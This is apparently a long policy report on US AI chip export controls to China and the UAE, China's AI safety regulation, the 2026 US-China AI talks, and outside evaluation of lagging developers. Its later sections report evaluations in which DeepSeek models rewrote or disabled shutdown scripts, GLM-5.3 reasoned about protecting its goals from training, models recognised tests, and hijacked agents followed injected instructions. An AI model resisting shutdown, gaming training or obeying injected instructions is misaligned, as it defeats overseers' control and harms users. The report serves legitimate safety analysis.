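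China would also struggle to replace American chips, since it can't make enough advanced ones. Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS that they were willing to give up Chinese AI technology mainly because they thought American technology was better. A Microsoft executive claimed that the UAE would soon find it too difficult to switch, because its software and data would depend on Microsoft's cloud. CSIS was sceptical. G42 has plenty of engineers, and it has deliberately bought chips from several suppliers so that its customers needn't care which ones they are using. But those suppliers, including Cerebras and Qualcomm, are also American, so buying from them makes G42 less dependent on Microsoft or Nvidia but gives it less protection if the US government restricts chip exports.

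If G42 broke its terms, the United States could stop the next shipment, but it couldn't easily recover the chips already in the UAE. Those chips might be useful for years, long enough to train several generations of models. The threat of refusing future chips is therefore better suited to keeping a buyer compliant over many years than to preventing one serious breach.

The November rule relies on this threat. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Whether they comply will help show how much leverage the United States keeps once chips are installed, but the deadline is not until February 2027.

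A bigger problem is that the United States may not be willing to stop selling. Nvidia wants the sales, American cloud companies want the cheap energy and fast construction, and MGX, an Emirati investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun also heads, is helping to fund OpenAI's data centres in the United States. The UAE therefore has leverage too. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the July rule would end the debate within the administration over licences for companies like G42. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* describes a change from case-by-case approvals to blanket clearance. Officials can still remove a company from the approved list, but they have to decide to do so, whereas under the old system they only had to withhold the next licence.

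President Trump's family also has financial ties to the buyers. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, and that the Commerce Department has promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX. This makes a threat to cut off the UAE harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that the money influenced the export rule.

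G42 still faces a deadline and limits on Chinese customers, so the United States is not yet like the profit-driven investor in Edmans and colleagues' model, who buys whether or not the company reforms. But the United States has so far used its leverage to exclude China and attract investment, and a demand for safety testing would have to compete with both goals.

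## Has cutting China off from chips changed its developers' safety practices?

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The aim was to limit China's capability, and Washington never offered to lift the controls in return for safer practices. Three weeks before the first rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in key technologies the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

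The controls therefore give a Chinese developer no reason to test its models, though they could still affect safety indirectly. A developer with fewer chips may take longer to build a dangerous model, or it may cut safety research to save compute for its products.

### The controls since 2022

The export rules of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China, such as the H800. The Commerce Department extended the controls to those chips in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20.

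In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, which stopped the sales until the administration let them resume in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the resumption was part of a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. So the administration was willing to bargain with access to chips, but it asked for magnets and money rather than safer AI development.

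In December 2025 Trump made a bigger offer: he would allow exports of the H200, which has more than six times the processing performance of the H20, in return for 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. Officials would now consider each licence application on its merits instead of presuming that they would refuse it.

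The text in the Federal Register requires the buyer to screen its customers so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely, and the applicant to list remote users from China and seven other places. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory has to confirm by testing that the chips match the licence application. The text doesn't require anyone to test the models that the buyer trains on them.

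| Date | What the United States did | What could earn access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the most advanced chips | No stated conditions |
| October 2023 | Extended the controls to weaker chips and to Chinese-owned companies abroad | No stated conditions |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20 | No stated conditions |
| July 2025 | Let sales of the H20 resume | Magnets from China, then 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales |
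| January 2026 | Began considering H200 licences case by case | A 25% payment, civilian use, and checks on customers and chips |
| May 2026 | Confirmed that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences | Nothing new |
| November 2026 | Required licences for five more countries, and for data centres serving Chinese companies | Officials' approval |

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies outside China that have a Chinese parent. Exporters began asking whether this requirement still applied after the Biden administration moved part of it into its AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied, but allowed legitimate data centres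 to keep using the chips they already had.

### Rented and diverted chips

Chinese developers could also get around the controls by renting computing power in other countries or using chips diverted from approved buyers. Diversion is secret, so nobody can measure it well. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Middlemen stood to earn more because the legal sellers had left, as did the countries that traded with Cuba during the American embargo.

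The rule of November 2026 is meant to close both routes. 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, explains that earlier controls were mostly based on where chips went, while this one also considers who uses them. One part requires a licence for the most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, except when the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The other part, which also affects G42, is the licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

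The data-centre threshold of roughly 750 H100s is fairly strict for a developer training a large model. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, and an H800 counts the same as an H100 under the rule. A data centre could therefore supply a little over a third of that cluster before it needed a licence. The rule also counts linked data centres together, but exempts some commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops.

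Enforcement is less certain. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation into a Singapore company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026) points out that the rule also gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. That discretion lets officials respond to new evasion tactics, but makes it harder for buyers to know how to stay in good standing.

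Some of the economic cost falls on countries other than the United States and China. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, predicted that the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia. A few days before the rule came out, Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of powerful chips. If it passes one, the United States will have changed another government's conduct, but this change too will concern chip security rather than developers' safety practices.

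### How much capability did the controls cost China?

China has much less compute than the United States. In a dataset of AI supercomputers compiled for Epoch AI, a research group, American machines had about 75% of the total performance in March 2025 and Chinese ones about 15%. This five-to-one ratio is rough because the dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and Chinese operators have become more secretive.

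The gap in new chips may be larger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much total AI computing power as Nvidia that year and 4% in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Both men have defended the controls, but Chinese developers also complain of a chip shortage.

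DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American developers could use huge amounts of compute for research, while his team used most of its own to serve customers. Both men are interested parties too, since a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for trailing. But they were admitting a weakness to investors and rivals, which makes their claims more believable.

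Chinese models trail American ones by less than the hardware gap might suggest. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that since 2023 the best Chinese models had taken an average of seven months to match American ones, with a range of four to fourteen. Developers can make up for some missing chips with more efficient methods and published research. They can also distil the leading models, which means training a new model on another's answers, and chip controls don't stop this. A commentary by Fudan CGAIG, an AI governance centre at a Shanghai university, describes a White House memorandum alleging that groups mainly based in China ran "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models.

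Chinese developers were already behind in 2022, before the controls could have had much effect, and they might have stayed behind with all the chips they wanted, so we shouldn't credit the controls with the whole seven-month gap. DeepSeek's success doesn't prove that the controls failed, because the company trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to be legal under the first version of the rules. The effects of tighter rules and a faster-growing American stock of chips could take years to show up in the models.

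Part of China's current chip shortage results from its own drive for self-reliance, and Washington could not end that part by approving more licences. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence, and that they had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own. Beijing has also pressed companies to buy domestic chips.

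The controls probably reduced China's compute a lot and slowed its leading developers somewhat. They could explain anywhere from almost none to most of the lag in China's models, and the available estimates can't narrow that range much because nobody can observe what would have happened if China had kept its access to chips.

### What China does about AI safety

Chinese AI regulation is stricter than American regulation in several ways, but most of it concerns what chatbots say. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. To prepare under a technical standard issued in February 2024, the developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model has to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them and refuse at least 95% of the questions on a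 separate list.

The 31 risks include challenges to the political system, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and breaches of privacy. None is specifically about helping someone build a biological weapon, or about a model that resists human control. The standard mentions such dangers only as longer-term risks that developers should watch. A company can therefore do very well on this test and still know very little about whether its model poses the dangers that frontier safety frameworks address.

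Chinese officials have become more interested in the larger dangers of AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. A government-backed governance framework, revised that September, covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But the framework is only guidance, and developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

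#### A framework from Shanghai

The nearest Chinese equivalent of an American frontier safety framework came from outside the big companies. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a risk management framework. It sets "red lines", thresholds a model must not cross, and "yellow lines", which give early warning. It covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and models that copy themselves or deceive their overseers.

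The laboratory also tested recent models against the thresholds and published the results. It found that none had crossed a red line but many had crossed a yellow one, especially for their ability to persuade people. This is serious work, and it goes further than several companies that signed the Seoul commitments have gone. But the laboratory can't make Alibaba or DeepSeek follow its framework.

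#### What the developers do

The companies' practice is patchier. The Chinese industry's own commitments set no thresholds, but DeepSeek disclosed some safety testing in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It said adding an external filter made the model safer, but anyone can download R1 and run it without the filter.

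That same month, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported much worse results. With a common jailbreak, one version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre isn't neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. Still, bias alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, and DeepSeek's own advice to add a filter supports the finding.

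### Can any of this be traced to the controls?

The history of Chinese AI regulation suggests that its causes were mostly domestic. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, seven months before the first chip controls, and regulators had published draft rules on deepfakes that January. The 2023 chatbot rules continued in the same direction. They require political reliability, which the United States never requested, and they followed the arrival of ChatGPT, which alarmed regulators in many countries that faced no chip controls.

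Foreign influence is easier to find in the more recent work on catastrophic risks, but it came through contact. The Shanghai framework uses thresholds and early warnings much like those in Western frameworks, and it appeared fourteen months after the Seoul summit called on companies to write such frameworks. Chinese researchers could read the Western ones with or without access to chips. The similarity and timing are weak evidence that engagement helped, since the laboratory might have developed something similar anyway.

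Z.ai's case shows how little the two policies were connected. In January 2025, eight months after Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List for helping to modernise China's military. American companies can't supply organisations on the list without a licence. A listed company can ask to be removed, but officials decide based on national security and foreign policy. Publishing the promised safety framework would not have met any stated condition for removal. A year after the listing, Z.ai announced an image model that it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware.

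Comparing safety scores doesn't settle the question either, because the controls have applied to every leading Chinese developer, leaving no similar Chinese company with unrestricted access to chips for comparison. In the AI Safety Index, both Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI and Mistral, which can freely buy the best chips. This result makes it hard to argue that a chip shortage is the main cause of weak safety practices, but it isn't evidence that shortages make developers careful, because the four companies differ in too many other ways.

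The controls may well have done some harm. If most of a team's chips are busy serving customers, as Lin described, experiments that won't improve the product are an obvious thing to cut, and those include much safety research. A shortage of chips for serving foreign customers could also make publishing a model's weights more attractive, because other companies then supply the compute. Once the weights are public, anyone can strip out the safeguards. Both effects are plausible, but DeepSeek and Alibaba also have commercial and ideological reasons to publish their models, and no study has separated the influence of those reasons from that of the chip shortage.

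We can't tell from the evidence whether the chip controls improved or worsened Chinese developers' safety practices. They probably made little difference either way, because they set no safety conditions and the developers had stronger domestic reasons for what they did. There is no public record of a Chinese company improving its safety testing to get American chips.

### The talks of 2026

While tightening the controls, the United States also resumed talks with China about AI risks. Biden administration officials had met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Those talks lapsed when Trump took office.

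Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the AI talks, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Officials met in September, a few days before Xi visited Washington, and China called the economic and trade consultations held around those meetings candid and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

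#### The September agreement

The American and Chinese governments published almost the same account of what they agreed in Washington, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The two governments set up a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The American version uses "super intelligence" throughout where the Chinese one uses "AI", although The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported the White House saying the leaders had agreed on the new term.

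Bessent later gave the fullest description of the dialogue's purpose, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to avoid misunderstandings between their systems (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The exchange on testing is the only part of the agreement that directly concerns developers' behavior. It could help a developer that is unable to test for dangerous capabilities, but not one that is unwilling to.

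The channel could be useful even if it changes nothing inside the companies. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and attacked American computers, a prompt warning might stop Washington from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public details on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The public statements also include no penalty for staying silent, which a government would be tempted to do after an embarrassing accident.

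This dialogue is close to what is called unconditional engagement between states, because neither side has to do anything to stay in it. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking and repeated its view that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)).

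#### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Commerce Department had announced its new chip rule three days earlier, as Trump set off for Asia, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting, according to Morrison Foerster. Reuters noted in its report on the rule that Trump often makes threats or takes action over technology before he meets Xi. It is hard to see what the United States wanted in exchange this time, since it didn't publicly offer to soften the rule.

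Reports differ on what Xi and Trump agreed about AI. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, but none on AI. Some news sites reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

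Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on something more specific. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These standards differ because armies make many small decisions that nobody would call major. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

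Even by Bessent's account, the agreement covers how armies use AI and places no requirements on the companies that build it. The official Chinese account doesn't mention the round of dialogue due in November or any exchange of testing methods. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip dispute also remained unresolved. The two countries have a new Board of Trade, but it handles only goods they consider nonsensitive, which presumably excludes advanced chips. There is no known forum in which China could trade better safety practices for access to them.

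### The case for keeping the controls

People who favour the controls, often called hawks, mostly argue that a lead gives American developers time for safety work, not that the controls make Chinese developers safer. If American developers are seven months ahead, they could spend three months making a new model safe and still release it four months before a Chinese rival caught up. Without a lead, hawks argue, any delay would hand the advantage to a less careful competitor. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that the controls mattered more after DeepSeek's success, because they could determine whether China matched the United States in powerful AI.

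Bessent made a related argument after the Shenzhen meeting, saying the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. This is a good reason to want a lead in defensive tools, but a less clear reason to restrict chips, since an attacker can use a model that already exists.

Advocates of engagement reply that the lead only helps if someone uses it to work on safety. No American developer has promised to do so, and several have weakened their earlier promises to pause. They blamed competition, but their closest competitors are other American developers, and keeping China seven months behind doesn't ease the race between OpenAI and Google. Amodei's company also competes with Chinese developers, so it gains from the controls whether or not the public does.

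That reply describes well how the companies behave today, but it is a weaker argument for lifting the controls, because a lead would also let the American government slow its own companies down without fearing that China would overtake them. Giving up the lead would remove that option, even if nobody has used it yet. Its value depends on whether Washington would ever use it, and Trump's promise never to stifle the technology makes that seem less likely.

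Hawks also argue that refusing chips now preserves leverage for later, since chips that China already owns can't be part of a future bargain. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the Beijing summit, takes a similarly guarded view of diplomacy, predicting that it will test commitments and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. But leverage can change behaviour only if the government is willing to trade it for something. The United States has now traded chips for magnets and for a share of Nvidia's revenue, so China has some reason to think the controls are negotiable, but no reason to think the United States would ask for safer practices in return.

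### The case for engagement

Engagers say the controls destroy the leverage they are meant to preserve, because they push China to make its own chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about half. Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but his argument fits the sanctions research, in which a target that finds a substitute is less likely to give way. The small number of orders for the H200 also fits his argument, because the US can't influence Chinese developers by offering chips that China has decided not to buy.

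Hawks answer that China would have developed its own chips anyway. It created a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and set ambitious self-sufficiency targets in 2015, years before the controls. They add that the substitutes are still poor, because separate restrictions keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

Both sides are partly right. The Chinese government wanted domestic chips long before 2022, but companies such as Alibaba had little reason to buy inferior ones while they could get Nvidia's. The export controls gave them a reason, and their orders now help pay for Huawei's next generation of chips. American leverage is therefore probably largest now and likely to shrink, unless the gap between the two countries' chips grows faster than China's willingness to accept it. A government that hopes to trade chips for safety will probably get less for them if it waits.

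Engagers also worry that Chinese and American developers have less contact than they used to. OpenAI cut off access to its models from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. An American researcher who wants to know how DeepSeek tests its models has to rely mostly on what the company publishes. But OpenAI and Anthropic's stated reasons included security and the copying of their models, and they might have restricted access even without chip controls. Contact alone also has a poor record of changing conduct, as American policy toward apartheid South Africa showed.

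The effect on trust is better documented. According to China's official account of the 2024 Geneva meeting, its delegation took a stern position on American restrictions in AI, so the controls took up part of a meeting about safety. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected it to tighten the controls further. Washington did so with the November rule. A Chinese official who had argued that the American interest in safety was sincere would have struggled to explain the timing.

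Yet distrust didn't stop the talks. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel after nearly four years of controls, and Xi raised AI safety in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect. The Soviet Union and the United States negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while refusing to sell each other military technology. China and the United States both fear accidents, and each wants to be warned of one even if it distrusts the other's motives.

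Distrust matters more for demands that require access to the companies' internal work. A warning about an accident reveals little, but letting foreigners test an unreleased model could expose its weaknesses and its maker's methods. If Chinese officials believe that the United States wants to hold China back whatever its companies do, they will see a request for such tests as espionage or another obstacle. Sullivan's statement about keeping the largest possible lead gave them good reason to believe this, and no administration since has named a safety practice that would get a Chinese developer better chips.

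## Should laggards be offered evaluations, safety methods and membership?

Chips are valuable to a laggard developer, but they also make its models more capable. A supplier or government could instead offer outside evaluations, safety methods or membership of a safety body. These cost much less to provide and mostly add little capability. But they are worth less to the developer, so a threat to withhold them may not change its behavior. If the developer doesn't mind losing a safety test, carrying out the threat leaves its model untested, and the public bears the risk.

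### What an outside evaluator does

An outside evaluator tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for dangerous tendencies, such as resisting shutdown. The evaluator also tries to get past the model's safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits that would cover the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, its protection against theft and the way it makes safety decisions.

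The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level one is the best that evaluators achieve today. At this level, they rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for a particular system. At level four, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can do this yet.

How much evaluators can learn depends on their access.

| Access | What it allows | Does the developer have to agree? |
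|---|---|---|
| The public service | Sending requests and studying the answers | Not usually, though it can close the account |
| Published weights | Running the model on any computer, removing its safeguards and studying its internal workings | No |
| An unreleased model | Finding problems before the public can use the model | Yes |
| Training records and staff | Tracing how a behaviour arose and checking the company's claims | Yes |

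Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, as Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, so anyone with enough chips can test them without the developer's permission.

### Testing without permission

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cloud chips in April 2026. The model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind the leaders. CAISI picked its benchmarks in advance and included two that aren't public, which makes its estimate more believable than DeepSeek's. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

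That evaluation covered only capability and cost. CAISI's September 2025 test of three older DeepSeek models, which found them easy to jailbreak, also covered hijacking. In a hijacking, an attacker slips malicious instructions to an AI agent while it works for someone else. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' login details.

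CAISI has since assessed other Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NIST. It also tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Washington has a practical reason to continue, because American businesses already use Chinese models widely, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November. The committee also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

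These tests help customers, but a Chinese developer is unlikely to see them as a favour. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the 2025 results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". If CAISI offered to help DeepSeek find flaws before a release, the company might reasonably expect CAISI to publicise them.

Competitors test each other's models too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that simple techniques usually got past the safeguards of Z.ai's newest model, GLM-5.3. Anthropic gains if customers distrust Z.ai, but anyone who doubts the result can download the model and repeat the test.

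#### What Apollo found in GLM-5.3

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, was reading records of routine tests when it noticed the same model reasoning about its own training (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). Developers train models partly by reinforcing some of their actions, which makes similar actions more likely later. GLM-5.3 occasionally took this into account when deciding what to do, although nothing in the tests mentioned training.

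A model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well throughout training so that training doesn't change its goals, then pursue them after release. As far as anyone can tell, GLM-5.3 wasn't doing this. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developer wanted.

Højmark and Newman guess that the habit developed from the model's attempts to work out what would score well in training. Checking this would require access to the training run, which only Z.ai can give. They want evaluators to study such reasoning during training, and they urge any developer that finds it to say so publicly.

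Published weights thus let outsiders discover a problem without the developer's help, but often not its cause. Outsiders also discover it only after the weights are public, when nobody can recall the model (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

### What the developer's cooperation adds

A cooperative developer can let evaluators test a model before release, while it can still fix the model or hold it back. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some evaluators now get days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get. They often share one connection with other testers and reach its usage limit before they can finish. Companies give this access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", according to former METR researcher Lawrence Chan.

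Good tests are also expensive, so offering free evaluations is cheap only compared with offering chips. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one realistic hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Some models can also tell a test from real use, and may behave better when they think they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. That requires trust on both sides. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that developers want to protect their models and evaluators want to protect their test questions. A developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass the test.

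#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has the best overall grade in the AI Safety Index and cooperates with evaluators, but its evidence was still too weak to confidently rule out misalignment in its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined the company's claim that such misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

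This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither. It shared much more unpublished data for a later review of the risks from AI that automates AI research. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

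A laggard could therefore invite outside evaluators and get a mildly reassuring report, yet still have shown very little. Anyone who rewards a developer for an outside evaluation needs to check what the evaluators could see.

### Would a laggard miss being tested?

After receiving a failing grade in July 2026, DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that co-wrote the Shanghai safety framework, to test the August version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that the two agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the results, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. On that point the terms were stricter than those METR accepted for its October review of Anthropic. But Concordia AI could only send the model requests and study its responses, whereas METR read a confidential report.

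Concordia AI found the August version much safer than the April version, though skilled attackers could still defeat its safeguards. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script 40% of the time, or 12% with extra guardrails. It often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so the true rates are uncertain. The evaluation came out in November, three months after the version it covered.

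Outside firms have also tested models from other Chinese developers. Stan reports that Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release. One of them, Fangcun AI, also tested a newer DeepSeek model without funding or special access from DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in 2% when explicitly told to allow shutdown.

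DeepSeek hasn't explained why it paid for the evaluation. It may have wanted to reassure customers or Chinese regulators. Nothing public suggests that a foreign supplier or government had asked for it in return for anything. Because DeepSeek could hire a firm in Beijing, it would lose little if American and British evaluators refused to work with it. A boycott by strict evaluators might send laggards to lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around.

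A developer that sells to foreign banks or governments has more at stake, since those customers may trust only certain evaluators. Even so, it would miss the evaluator's endorsement rather than the test itself. An evaluator can test every developer that gives it proper access and still endorse only those that do well.

### Which safety methods can rivals share?

Safety methods include training techniques, monitoring tools and written procedures. A leading developer or government may hesitate to share them with a rival, because some, such as training on human feedback, make models more useful as well as safer.

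Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, propose four questions to ask before cooperating:

- Could the work make AI more capable in general?
- Could it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
- Could it reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in the power grid?
- Could it give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

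They then applied these questions to four areas of safety research.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much compute a training run used | A hidden backdoor lets one side fake compliance | Easier to share |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side pushes standards that favour its own companies | Easier to share |
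| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build more capable models | Harder to share |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | The tests reveal how to get more out of a model | Harder to share |

Evaluations are among the harder things to share, because evaluators look for ways to get the best performance from a model to find out how dangerous it could be, and a developer can use the same methods to improve its products. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their reasoning models. Tests for bias or false answers carry much less risk, so they should be treated differently.

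Bucknall and colleagues based these judgements on argument rather than measurement, and did not compare the benefits of the four areas. They also say that rivals shouldn't avoid the harder areas altogether. Still, their ranking is convenient for anyone dealing with a laggard, because most bargains lack verification.

#### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union, its main Cold War enemy, basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

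Withholding the designs until Soviet behaviour improved would have made little sense. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States gained from the locks even if it got nothing in return.

More complicated safety work needs closer contact, which is easier to disrupt. American and Chinese nuclear scientists worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material from 1994 until 1999, when the exchange ended amid accusations of Chinese spying. An AI developer could, at almost no risk, publish a written procedure for a rival to copy, but sending its engineers to help would be harder to arrange and to defend at home.

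In Stafford and colleagues' race model, safety knowledge can make a cautious laggard bolder. That danger seems small with DeepSeek and Z.ai, since both already release highly capable models with weak safeguards.

#### Methods that nobody uses

A bigger problem is that a laggard may ignore what it receives. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, found in May that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model still worked unchanged on V4 Pro. Because the jailbreak was public, DeepSeek didn't need a partnership to learn about the flaw. Concordia AI's results suggest that the company had strengthened its safeguards by August, but they don't show whether it fixed this flaw.

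Free safety methods mostly help developers that are unable to do better on their own. For an unwilling developer, they make compliance easier without rewarding it. They can therefore strengthen an offer of chips or market access, but are unlikely to work alone. Withholding them from such a developer would be pointless, because it had no intention of using them.

### Who belongs to the safety bodies?

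Membership might seem a better bargaining tool than published evaluations and safety methods, which developers can download. The two best-known membership bodies are the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are companies, and an international network of government AI safety institutes.
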